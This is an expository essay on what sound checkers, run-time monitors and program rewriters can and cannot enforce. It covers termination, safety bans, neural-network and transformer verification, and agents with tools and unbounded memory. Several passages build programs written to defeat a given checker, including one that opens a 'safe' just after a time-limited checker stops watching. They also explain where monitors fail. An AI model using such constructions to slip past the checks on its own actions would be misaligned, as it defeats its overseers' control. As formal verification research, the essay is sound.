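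## What a sound checker must leave out

A sound termination analyzer accepts a program only if it stops on every input. No analyzer can accept all such programs and no others, so a sound one must leave some out. This would matter little if each omitted program had an equivalent version that the analyzer accepted, but some have none. A sound safety checker can avoid this problem if a machine can recognise the forbidden act, because every safe program then has an equivalent version that the checker can accept.

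### A function that no accepted program computes

We can run the analyzer on every program text, shortest first, and list the programs it accepts as p<sub>0</sub>, p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on. We assume that the analyzer always returns a verdict, as a tool with a time limit does, and that the list never ends. (An analyzer that accepts only finitely many programs leaves out far more.) We then define a function d by d(n) = p<sub>n</sub>(n) + 1. For example, if p<sub>0</sub> always outputs 0, p<sub>1</sub> doubles its input and p<sub>2</sub> squares it, then d(0) = 1, d(1) = 3 and d(2) = 5.

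A short program computes d. On input n, it runs the analyzer through the texts until it reaches p<sub>n</sub>, runs p<sub>n</sub> on n, and adds 1 to the result. It always reaches p<sub>n</sub> because the list is endless and the analyzer always returns a verdict, and p<sub>n</sub> halts on n because the analyzer is sound. The program for d is therefore total.

No program on the list computes d, because p<sub>n</sub> and d give different outputs on input n. The analyzer therefore leaves out every program that computes d, including the one just described. Tourlakis used the same construction to prove that the total programs are not confirmable, but here it also shows that a whole function is missing. On the mailing list for Agda, a programming language with a built-in termination checker, a user asked whether some decidable set of terminating programs might contain at least one program for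 every total function. Mota (2014) replied with this argument in *Theoretical limits of termination checking (reference request)*.

The developers could add a program for d to the analyzer as an exception, but this changes the list, and the new list has a new d. The analyzer also cannot accept the program for d that runs that same analyzer. If it did, the program would be on the list, say at position 50. On input 50, the program would find its own text and run itself on 50 again, repeating these steps forever. So anyone who knows that the analyzer is sound can conclude that the program for d stops, but the analyzer would be unsound if it accepted that program.

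In practice the loss may be small. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on the theory of verification, points out that a programmer can make any program total by adding a counter that ends each loop after, for example, 2<sup>100</sup> rounds. At a billion rounds per second, that takes about 40 trillion years, so the counters would not change any run that anyone could watch. But a guarantee that the program will stop within 40 trillion years is of little use to a customer waiting for an answer.

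### A safe program about as long as its checker

For the safety property, Pérez-Acle constructs a program, q, from the checker. The program searches through all possible certificates for one that the checker would accept as evidence that q is safe, and if it finds one, it opens the safe. To do this, q needs its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, shows how to write a program that can reproduce its own text while it runs.

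If the checker ever certified q, then q would find the certificate and open the safe, so the certificate would be false. A sound checker therefore never certifies q. This means q's search runs forever and the safe stays closed. So q is safe, but the checker leaves it out.

The text of q consists of the checker's text and a fixed amount of extra code, so a checker of n bits leaves out a safe program of about n bits. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple certifiers:

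- one that accepts a program if its text contains no instruction to open the safe;
- one that also requires the text to contain no loops;
- one that runs the program for 1,000 steps and accepts it if it stops without opening the safe;
- one that accepts a program if the instruction appears only in code that no run can reach.

The certifiers were 64 to 409 characters long, and each q was 938 to 949 characters longer than its certifier. No certifier accepted its own q, and none of the four q programs opened the safe within 100,000 steps. So a program that a sound checker leaves out can be short enough for a person to write. A bigger checker may well certify one of these four, but it would leave out a q of its own.

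A similar program defeats fast checkers when there is a deadline. Suppose a checker only has to determine whether a program opens the safe within T steps. Pérez-Acle's program runs the checker on the program's own text, opens the safe if the verdict is "accept", and otherwise does nothing. If the checker finishes comfortably before the deadline, its verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take about T steps on some programs, which is roughly as long as running them in a sandbox (an isolated environment where they can do no damage). A sound checker that always finishes much sooner must leave out some program that doesn't open the safe within T steps. In one of his simulations, a checker ran programs for only T/2 steps and accepted the program written against it, which opened the safe two steps after the checker finished.

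Pérez-Acle also describes a counterpart of q for termination. On input n, this program tries only the first n possible certificates. If one of them certifies that the program itself is total, it loops forever, and otherwise it outputs 0. A sound analyzer never certifies the program, so the program outputs 0 on every input. But the one-line program "output 0" does the same, and an analyzer can easily accept that. The construction therefore shows only that a sound analyzer must leave out one particular program, whereas d shows that it must leave out every program with a certain behaviour.

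### Deleting the forbidden instruction

The program q does nothing visible, so an empty loop has the same behaviour and is easy to certify. Every safe program has an equivalent that is easy to certify, made by replacing each instruction to open the safe with an instruction to stop. No run of a safe program reaches those instructions, so the change doesn't affect its observable behaviour. The new program contains no instruction to open the safe, so the simplest of the four certifiers accepts it. Although a sound safety checker must leave out some safe programs, it can still accept a program that behaves the same way as each one it leaves out.

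The edited Goldbach program keeps the safe closed whether or not the conjecture is true, because it stops if it reaches a counterexample. The person who made the edit still doesn't know whether it changed anything, because finding out whether the original program would ever have opened the safe would settle the conjecture.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), study a more general form of this technique, which they call program rewriting. A rewriter must turn every program into one that obeys the policy and preserve the behaviour of every program that already obeyed. In one of their examples, no program may write to the first 512 cells of storage, which hold the boot sector of a disk. Programs use the same write instruction for every cell and may compute the address as they run, so there is no separate instruction for the rewriter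 to delete. Instead, it adds a check before each step that ends the program if that step would write to a protected cell. Programs that never write to those cells behave as before but run more slowly.

No rewriter can do this for termination. Suppose a rewriter could turn every program into a total program without changing what the already total ones compute. Applying it to every program text would produce a list of total programs that included at least one for every total function. But the function d for that list is total, and no program on the list computes it, so the rewriter cannot exist.

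Rewriting also fails to ensure safety if the harm is not an event that a machine can recognise. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that his forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm. An agent that writes emails might be forbidden to mislead its readers. Honest and misleading emails use the same "send" instruction, so deleting that instruction would stop both. Checking each email before it is sent would require an exact test for misleading text, and nobody has one. The deletion at PocketOS is similarly hard to rule out, because the same command has legitimate uses.

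Hamlen and colleagues say enforcement may fail either because a mechanism lacks the computing power to prevent a violation, even though it can observe the relevant events, or because it cannot observe the events that matter to the policy. A different mechanism might succeed in the first case, but in the second, no mechanism that observes the same events will do better. The misleading emails are closer to the second case, because the software can process every word of them but cannot observe whether a reader will come to believe something false.

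### Goodstein sequences

The function d is artificial, since it is built only to differ from a list. Goodstein sequences, which the logician Reuben Goodstein introduced in 1944, give a more natural example of a program that always stops but a reasonable checker leaves out.

The first term is 4, which is 2<sup>2</sup> in powers of 2. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3<sup>3</sup> − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2 × 3<sup>2</sup> + 2 × 3 + 2. Changing the base from 3 to 4, but not the multipliers, and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next terms are 60, 83 and 109. For larger numbers, the exponents, and the exponents of exponents, are also written in the current base. The terms can then grow extremely fast. Starting from 266, the next two are about 10<sup>38</sup> and 10<sup>616</sup>.

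Yet every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0. *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (Kirby and Paris, 1982) gives the number of steps for the sequence that starts at 4 as 3 × 2<sup>402,653,211</sup> − 3, which has more than 121 million digits.

We can show that the sequence from 4 must end by recording 26 as (2, 2, 2), meaning two squares of the base, two copies of the base and two units. The next records are (2, 2, 1), (2, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 5). Changing the base does not change the record. Subtracting 1 lowers the last nonzero entry and may make the entries after it large. The first entry can fall only twice. While it stays fixed, the second can fall only finitely many times, and while both stay fixed, the third can fall only finitely many times. The record must therefore reach (0, 0, 0). When the base also appears in the exponents, the proof replaces these records with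 ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity but still cannot decrease forever.

Kirby and Paris proved that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. It can prove this for any single starting number, because a finite run that reaches 0 amounts to a proof. They also showed that it can prove this for all starting numbers whose towers of exponents stay below a fixed height, so it fails only when one proof has to cover towers of every height.

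The obstacle is how quickly the number of steps grows. Caicedo (2007), in *Goodstein's function*, derives the unprovability by comparing this growth with a standard scale of fast-growing functions. Peano arithmetic can prove that a program is total only if the function it computes stays below a certain level on the scale, and the number of steps in a Goodstein sequence rises above that level. So a checker that requires a termination proof in Peano arithmetic leaves out every program that computes this number. If a program runs through the sequence but reports only the final 0, it can be replaced with one that outputs 0 immediately, which the checker can accept.

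A checker with stronger axioms can accept the Goodstein program, for instance if its axioms include the principle that the ordinals in the proof never descend forever. The logician Gerhard Gentzen used this principle in the 1930s to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If the stronger checker is sound, it still has its own function d.

### A list of what must be admitted

An operator may not need every safe program. Suppose a gatekeeper must admit certain safe programs, may admit or refuse the other safe ones, and must admit no unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle calls a list that contains every required program and no unsafe program a separator. He proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet these requirements exactly when some separator is decidable, and that a gatekeeper that may keep programs waiting indefinitely can meet them exactly when some separator is confirmable.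 This follows because the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form a separator, and any procedure for a separator can be used as the gatekeeper.

For example, suppose the operator needs only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A gatekeeper can recognise these from their text. These programs never open the safe, publish nothing and always stop, so one simple list works for safety, confidentiality and termination, even though all three are undecidable in general.

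A sound gatekeeper cannot admit every safe program, because its list would then be exactly the set of safe programs, which is not confirmable. Making some requests optional does not always help. In Pérez-Acle's example, each request carries a mark, and the gatekeeper must admit a safe program only if the mark is 1. This makes many safe requests optional, but anyone can submit any program with the mark 1, so the gatekeeper would still have to confirm every safe program.

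The operator's requirement therefore matters as much as the quality of the checker. An operator who cares about behaviour can require developers to submit programs without the forbidden instruction. This excludes no safe behaviour, because every safe program has an equivalent without that instruction. For termination, however, any machine-checkable requirement that guarantees it will exclude every program for some total computable functions.

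### Languages in which every program stops

Language designers can build the check into the language. Turner's *Total Functional Programming* proposes a discipline for writing programs that excludes non-termination. Such languages typically let a program call itself only on a smaller part of its input. For example, a program that adds up a list may call itself on the list without its first item. The list gets shorter with each call, so the calls must end.

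Such a language cannot express every total function. A Haskell mailing list message, *on termination*, presents the diagonal argument using an evaluator, which is a program that takes the code of any program in the language and an input, and computes the result. The evaluator is total because every program it runs is total. But if the language could express it, one could use it to write the language's own d, which no program in the language computes. So no language of this kind can express its own evaluator.

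These languages also do not make bans easier to verify, because safety is undecidable even when every program stops. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives an example program of about ten lines. Every loop in it counts down to a limit, and the program crashes on some input only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

### Proofs, monitors and rewriters

With proof-carrying code, the developer sends a proof along with the program, and the operator's verifier only has to check the proof. Hamlen and colleagues explain that the power of this method depends on whether one is judging a program together with its proof or the program alone. It is decidable whether a given proof shows that a given program obeys the policy, but the existence of such a proof for a given program is only confirmable, by going through all proofs in order. Some safe programs therefore have no proof that the verifier would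 accept, including the version of q that searches for proofs of its own safety. But developers can choose programs they know how to prove safe. Some compilers produce the program and its proof together, and may add run-time checks to prevent violations.

For other mechanisms, Hamlen and colleagues work out which policies each can enforce while leaving obedient programs undisturbed:

| Mechanism | Policies it can enforce | Example |
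|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs | Decidable policies | Stops within 100 steps |
| A monitor, which intervenes while the program runs | Pi-1 policies that a rewriter can also enforce | Never writes to the boot sector |
| A rewriter, which changes the program before it runs | A class that matches no level of the hierarchy | Behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

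A run-time monitor can enforce a ban that no static analysis can decide, because it does not have to predict the whole run. It only has to block the forbidden event when it is about to happen. However, the checks slow the program down, and the monitor may intervene when the program has already done part of its work, which someone must then undo. A static analysis finds the problem before the program starts.

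Hamlen and colleagues show that monitors cannot enforce every Pi-1 policy, although earlier work by Schneider and by Viswanathan had suggested they could. To enforce a policy, a monitor must be able to intervene in time and without violating that policy. For example, a monitor that can only end the program cannot enforce a rule that programs must never end.

Their example about timing involves a service that lends a resource to one program at a time. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another, and the first program must not use it again. A monitor can detect a forbidden use when the program attempts it, but by then a second program may hold the resource, and the service cannot revoke either program's access. To prevent the conflict, the monitor would have to determine at the announcement whether the program will ever use the resource again, which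 is as hard as the halting problem.

Pérez-Acle reports a related result by Ray (2026) about gates that check an AI agent's tool calls before they take effect. A gate can enforce a ban on certain sequences of calls if it can recognise at each point whether the calls so far are acceptable.

Rewriters can enforce some policies outside Pi-1. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and every program must behave exactly as it would if the file were absent. A monitor could run two copies of the program, one with the file and one without, but the copies might do the same things at different speeds, so the monitor could wait forever for one to catch up. A rewriter can instead change the program so that the directory listing never includes the file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program can no longer react to it, so the rewriter doesn't need to determine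 which kind of program it is changing.

But no rewriter can enforce certain policies that look simpler. One is that a program must stop on at least one input, even though a single run can prove compliance. Hamlen and colleagues take any program M and build a second program that, given a number i and an input s, runs M on s for i steps, stops if M has stopped, and otherwise loops forever. A rewriter would have to turn this second program into one that stops on some pair (i, s), and a search would find such a pair. If M stops on s within i steps, then M obeys the policy. If it doesn't, the rewriter has changed the second program's behaviour, which it may do only if that program never stops on any input, and in that case M never stops either. This procedure would decide whether M stops on at least one input, which no algorithm can do.

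## How the results carry over to neural networks

A feedforward network has no loops. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines it as a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and applies a simple function to the results. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. A pass through the network therefore always stops after a number of operations that can be calculated in advance. A language model runs one pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces, so it also stops if its output has a maximum length.

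### Finitely many inputs

Rice's theorem assumes programs with no fixed limit on time or memory. A language model with a fixed context, the maximum length of text it can take in, does not meet that assumption. In round figures, a large model might have a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a context of one million tokens. Each position can hold any token in the vocabulary, so there are 200,000<sup>1,000,000</sup> inputs of full length, or about 10<sup>5,300,000</sup>. Including shorter inputs barely changes the total.

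The model also stores its weights and intermediate results in a fixed number of bits, so a computer can reproduce each pass exactly. A checker could in principle run the model on every input and look for the forbidden command in the outputs. If the model picks its tokens at random, the checker can follow every possible continuation, and the limit on output length keeps their number finite. This check always finishes with the right answer, so safety is decidable for these models and Rice's theorem does not apply to them.

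However, nobody could carry out the check by trying inputs one at a time, because there are already 10<sup>106</sup> inputs of just 20 tokens, which is about one sentence. Some checkers can cover many inputs at once. For the small network max(0, 2x + 1), a single calculation covered infinitely many. Whether some checker can be that efficient on every network is a question for complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require.

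### From a logical formula to a network

Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks, which use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The verification problem is to decide whether any input in a given region produces an output in a forbidden region. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with showing that this problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

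A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

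To turn a formula into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Bollig gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x − y) + y. On zeros and ones, this is "or". Similarly, 1 − x is "not", and the smaller of two numbers is "and". Joining these pieces gives a network about as large as the formula. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or not b)" becomes

min(max(a, b), max(1 − a, 1 − b)).

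The inputs a = 1 and b = 0 give 1, so they make the formula true. If both inputs are 1, the output is 0.

The network also accepts fractions, which have no logical meaning, but these cause no trouble if the requirement is that the output never exceeds 0.5. Setting both inputs to 0.5, for example, gives 0.5. Suppose the formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause consists of variables or negated variables joined by "or". If the output exceeds 0.5, every clause contains a term above 0.5. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 turns those terms into 1, so the rounded inputs make the formula true. The network therefore breaks the requirement exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and a fast checker for all ReLU networks would also solve every problem in NP quickly.

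Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete. A violation always has a short certificate, because some input that causes it can be written with polynomially many digits. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem and is coNP-complete. Bournez and colleagues point out that this is what verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN certify. No known method gives every safe network a short proof of its safety. Unlimited programs showed a similar asymmetry, since their violations can be confirmed but their safety cannot. For ReLU networks, a long enough calculation can always settle safety, so the asymmetry is in whether a short certificate exists.

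NP-completeness alone does not show that verification takes exponential time. To show that, researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which every algorithm for satisfiability needs exponential time on some formulas, even if each clause has only three terms. Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. This result does not make verifiers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

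The hardness result is about the class of all ReLU networks, and many networks in that class are easy. If a formula contains no "not", setting every variable to true satisfies it, so the corresponding network is easy to verify, however large it is. We can't tell from the theorem whether a particular trained network is one of the hard ones.

### Running a small network repeatedly

Bournez and colleagues show how to build, for any Turing machine, a neural network that simulates it exactly. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. The network has at most four neurons in each layer. On each pass, it turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, which become its next input. It uses a fixed number of passes to simulate each of the machine's steps.

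To simulate a Turing machine, a neural network must store a tape of any length in a few numbers. Bournez and colleagues use a method that goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag (1991). They write the digit 1 for each 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for each 1, then read these digits as a fraction in base 4. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 0.484375 in decimal. The number lies between 0.25 and 0.5 if its first digit is 1, and between 0.75 and 1 if its first digit is 3. A ReLU network needs the gap between these ranges because its output cannot jump from one value to another. The output can rise from 0 to 1 across the gap, so the network reads the symbol correctly on both sides. To move along the tape, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit it has just read.

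One of the four numbers holds the tape to the left of the machine's current position. Another holds the rest of the tape and the machine's internal state, and a third is working space. The fourth starts at 0, becomes positive if the network reads a digit that the encoding doesn't use, and never decreases. It is needed because a verifier usually has to consider a whole region of starting points, and most of these contain such digits and encode no tape. One of them might reach the forbidden region by accident, so that region includes only points where the fourth number is still 0.

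The problem is now to decide whether any starting point reaches the forbidden region within T passes. Without the limit T, the problem is undecidable even for a single starting point, because the network reaches the region exactly when the machine halts. With a limit, the difficulty depends on whether T is written in unary or binary, because complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the problem's description. In unary, a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks, so the run is not much longer than the description, and the problem is NP-complete. In binary, the same limit takes ten digits, so the run can be exponentially longer than the description, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXP-complete problem, but nobody has proved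 this for NP-complete problems.

The undecidability depends on unlimited precision. Each move along the tape multiplies a number, and any rounding error in it, by 4. If the network stored each number in 16 bits, each could hold only eight base-4 digits. The four numbers together would have 2<sup>64</sup> possible states, so the network would have to repeat a state within that many passes, which would make safety decidable.

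Bournez and colleagues note that their worst-case analysis does not explain how verifiers behave on trained networks. Their construction relies on pulling nearby points apart, which some network designs prevent. They believe, but have not proved, that limiting the number of passes would make such designs easier to verify than the NEXP result suggests.

### Transformers and long inputs

Large language models are transformers, networks that use attention to let each position in a text draw on information from other positions. A single pass through a transformer stops, but verifying one can still be undecidable if its input may have any length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that this is true of deciding whether a given encoder from an idealised class accepts at least one input. These encoders are transformers that read a text and accept or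 reject it. For safety, accepting an input can stand for producing any forbidden output.

The proof uses a puzzle in which tiles fill a staircase, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. A set of rules specifies which tiles may be neighbours and which must come first and last. Each row can record the next step of a computation, so no algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether a valid staircase of some size exists.

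Checking a finished staircase is much easier, and an encoder with four layers can do it. The input lists the tiles row by row. For example, the tile at position 5 is the second in row three, and the tile below it is the second in row four, at position 8. The encoder uses attention to find the tile at position 8 and tests whether the rules allow the two to be neighbours. It accepts the input if every test succeeds. It therefore accepts some input exactly when a valid staircase exists, and no algorithm can decide whether one exists for every set of rules.

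To find the right tiles, the encoder needs enough precision to tell positions apart. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. With a fixed number of bits, the problem becomes decidable. The encoder can then make only a limited number of distinctions, so a very long input must contain stretches whose removal would not change the verdict. If the encoder's representation of positions repeats at regular intervals, as is common in practice, this implies that an encoder that accepts at least one input also accepts one of at most exponential length. A checker can therefore try all inputs up to that length. If the encoder may represent positions in any way, the problem is still decidable, but it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXP.

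Limiting the input's length also makes the problem decidable. Its complexity follows the same pattern as for networks that run repeatedly. The problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary.

These encoders use hardmax attention, in which a position draws only on the positions with the highest scores. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the same results hold for softmax, the smoother method that most transformers use. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), Sälzer and others have since proved that the problem is undecidable for softmax transformers with two layers. The same paper also considers a setting closer to a deployed model, with limited input length and finite arithmetic. It proves that deciding whether a transformer never produces a particular output is then coNP-complete, even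 with two attention layers.

Comparing two models can be harder still. A developer might want to know whether a new model behaves exactly like one that people already trust. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies transformers in which each position attends to exactly one position, and proves that deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete, so any algorithm for the problem needs exponential memory in the worst case. Undecidability also arises for state space models, which read a text one token at a time and update a stored state. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) shows that the question of whether such a model accepts any input is undecidable in general but decidable under two restrictions motivated by practice.

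Sälzer and colleagues designed an encoder for each set of tiling rules, and training might never produce a similar one. Their theorem rules out a checker that is automatic, sound and complete for the whole class. It allows checkers that sometimes return "unknown", and these might succeed on most encoders that people use.

### Sigmoid, tanh and the exponential function

Some networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), or tanh instead of ReLU. Both contain exponentials, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can exactly verify every network that uses these functions, even for a single pass.

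A verification problem for a ReLU network is a statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement of this kind. In the 1950s he asked whether this remains true if the statements can also use e<sup>x</sup>. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) showed that his question is equivalent to asking whether verification is decidable for networks that can combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU.

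Translating a network into a statement is simple. For example, a sigmoid neuron with input x and output y becomes the equation y(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) = 1. Translating in the opposite direction relies on the theorem that every statement in Tarski's language is equivalent to one that begins "there are numbers such that" and contains no further quantifiers. A verification problem has this form because the goal is to determine whether any input causes a violation.

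The difficulty arises when a network's largest output exactly equals the limit it must stay below, such as 0.5. A checker can calculate the largest output to more and more decimal places, and if it is even slightly above or below 0.5, enough decimal places will show which. But if it is exactly 0.5, no number of decimal places will prove this. Simple algebra can prove it for a single sigmoid with inputs from −1 to 0, but no known method is certain to settle every such case when a network combines many exponentials.

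Schanuel's conjecture says, roughly, that the exponential function creates no algebraic relations between numbers except those that follow from its basic laws, such as e<sup>a+b</sup> = e<sup>a</sup>e<sup>b</sup>. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that if the conjecture is true, the answer to Tarski's question is yes. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) used this to show that verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if the conjecture holds. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a list of axioms that settles every statement in Tarski's language, again assuming the conjecture. A procedure could then decide any such statement by going through all proofs from these axioms until it found a proof of the statement or of its negation.

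Both questions still appear to be open. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) calls a positive answer to Tarski's question a conjecture, and *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) treats Schanuel's conjecture as unproved. AI systems have settled many old problems, but the logic results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of OpenAI's proofs up to 7 October, include neither of these.

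Ivanov and colleagues also proved, without assuming the conjecture, that verification is decidable for certain sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. They require e<sup>b</sup> to be rational for every bias b (the constant that a neuron adds), and they impose a similar condition on the limits of the inputs. Because e<sup>b</sup> is irrational for every rational b except 0, the theorem doesn't cover a network with a bias of 0.5, although they call their assumptions mild.

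The problem disappears if the checker has some tolerance. Suppose it must report a violation if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, must report none if every output stays more than 2δ away, and may give either answer in between. It then never has to recognise an exact tie. Bournez and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common smooth functions, even with six neurons per layer. Their result does not cover softmax, which also uses exponentials.

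Tarski's question doesn't arise for a deployed network either, because the network computes e<sup>x</sup> with a routine that rounds the result to one of finitely many values. Checking the rounded program is decidable, but a proof about the exact formula might not apply to it.

### The cost of a time limit

Pérez-Acle's budget theorem states how long an always-right checker needs when programs have a limit of T steps. On some programs, the checker itself takes at least a fixed fraction of T steps. The fraction depends on the checker but not on T. (This assumes a computer on which simulating another program slows it down by only a constant factor.)

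The program that does the opposite of the checker's verdict can be very short, because its text grows by only about one bit each time T doubles. If T is 2<sup>100</sup>, the text is about 100 bits longer than if T is 1, but an always-right checker needs on the order of 2<sup>100</sup> steps to judge it. So even when a program is short, examining its text is not always a faster substitute for running it for a long time.

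Pérez-Acle wrote programs of this kind against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was always right. At every limit, the other seven, including one that searched the text for the forbidden instruction and one that guessed at random, were wrong about the programs written against them.

Real machines are finite, but the theorem also shows that this helps little in practice. A machine with m bits of memory is safe forever if it is safe for its first 2<sup>m</sup> steps. By the budget theorem, every checker that is always right about such machines takes on the order of 2<sup>m</sup> steps on some of them.

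The budget theorem matters little for a single pass through a feedforward network on a single input. The pass uses each weight once, so its running time is short and roughly proportional to the network's size. Verification takes a lot of computation because there are so many inputs. The theorem matters more when a short description can produce a very long run, as with an agent that works in a loop.

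Programs written to defeat a checker are also unusual. Among Pérez-Acle's random 24-instruction programs, 30.2% of the unsafe ones passed an eight-step test, but only 0.2% passed a 32-step test. These figures would not reassure an operator who expects attackers, because an attacker can study the checker before choosing a program.

### Tools, memory and no step limit

An agent combines a model with software that runs it repeatedly, passes its commands to tools and returns the results. Questions about such a system's behaviour can remain decidable even when the number of steps is unlimited. Suppose a model generates text forever, always picks the most likely next token, and drops the oldest token whenever its context is full. Each new token then depends only on the context, which has a finite number of possible contents, about 10<sup>5,300,000</sup>. The contents must therefore repeat eventually,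 after which the model produces the same text over and over.

Safety can become undecidable if the agent also has external memory that can grow without limit. A Turing machine is a finite table of rules with an unlimited tape. If the table is in the agent's prompt and a file serves as the tape, the model only has to look up the right rule, change one symbol and move to a neighbouring one. A model that does this without error can simulate any Turing machine, even though the model itself is finite. No algorithm can then decide, for every prompt, whether the agent will ever open the safe. This result requires both unlimited memory and unlimited running time. If the agent stops after T steps, it can read only a finite part of the memory, so safety remains decidable.

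A transformer can also use its own output as memory. Sälzer and colleagues credit Pérez and colleagues (2021) with proving that transformers with an encoder and a decoder that writes output token by token are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) cites that paper, *Attention is Turing complete*, and work by Qiu and colleagues (2025) on the Turing completeness of prompting. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a more recent result for softmax transformers by Jiang and colleagues. Turing completeness requires unlimited working space, so a model with a fixed context, fixed precision and no outside storage is not Turing complete.

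An agent that can run code doesn't need to simulate a Turing machine token by token. It can write "run M, then open the safe" and submit it to an ordinary computer. Pérez-Acle gives three conditions under which his impossibility results apply to such an agent:

- it submits code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time;
- the rule concerns what the code visibly does;
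- every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check.

The Ethereum blockchain, for example, runs programs that users submit but limits the computation in each transaction. It therefore does not meet the running-time condition, and the budget theorem applies instead.

No physical computer has unlimited memory, so strictly speaking none meets that condition. But a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has 128 billion bits, and the worst case for an always-right checker would be on the order of 2<sup>128,000,000,000</sup> steps. If the agent can rent more storage whenever it needs it, the checker may have no fixed value of m to work with. Treating the memory as unlimited is then a reasonable simplification.

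These results also concern whole classes of agents or prompts, so the answer for a single agent may be obvious. Suppose an agent has a tool for opening the safe and will run any program in its prompt. Some prompt will make it open the safe, because a prompt can tell it to. The undecidable problem is to determine, for every prompt, whether the agent will open the safe. It is equally obvious that an agent with no means of opening the safe will never open it, however much memory it has.

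## How program analyzers perform on real code

No analyzer can recognise every terminating program, but existing ones recognise many. They usually try to prove that a loop terminates by finding a ranking function, which assigns a whole number to each state of the loop. The number is never negative at the start of a round and gets smaller with every round, so the loop must end.

### Finding a ranking function

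In a countdown loop that subtracts 1 from x while x is above 0, x itself is a ranking function, because it is positive at the start of every round and each round makes it smaller. Checking these two facts for a single round with an unspecified x covers every starting value.

*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example. While x is above 0, the loop subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. If x starts at 2 and y at −2, x takes the values 2, 4, 5, 5, 4, 2 and −1. Since x doesn't fall in every round, it is not a ranking function, and Li and colleagues show that no expression of the form ax + by + c is one either. But one can prove that the loop ends by splitting its run into two phases. In the first, −y falls each round until y is positive. In the second, each round subtracts a positive number from x, so x falls until the loop ends.

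Analyzers typically start from a template such as ax + by + c and solve for numbers a, b and c that make it a ranking function. If no such numbers exist, the analyzer can try a more complicated template or return "unknown". The failure of one template doesn't show that the loop runs forever. Every deterministic loop that terminates has a ranking function, namely the number of rounds left, but using it in a proof requires already knowing that this number is finite.

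This method fails on the Collatz loop. The loop takes a positive whole number n and, while n is above 1, halves it if it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop ends for every n, and Pérez-Acle treats it as open.

The number n is not a ranking function, because 7 becomes 22. An analyzer also can't show that n is always smaller after some fixed number of rounds. If n starts at 2<sup>k</sup> − 1, the loop alternates between the two operations and reaches 3<sup>k</sup> − 1 after 2k rounds, so 31 grows to 242 after ten rounds, and a larger k makes the growth last longer. The number of rounds left is no easier to work with, since it is 10 for n = 26 and 111 for n = 27. If the conjecture is true, a ranking function exists, but nobody has found one that they can prove falls in every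 round.

### The price of a wrong verdict

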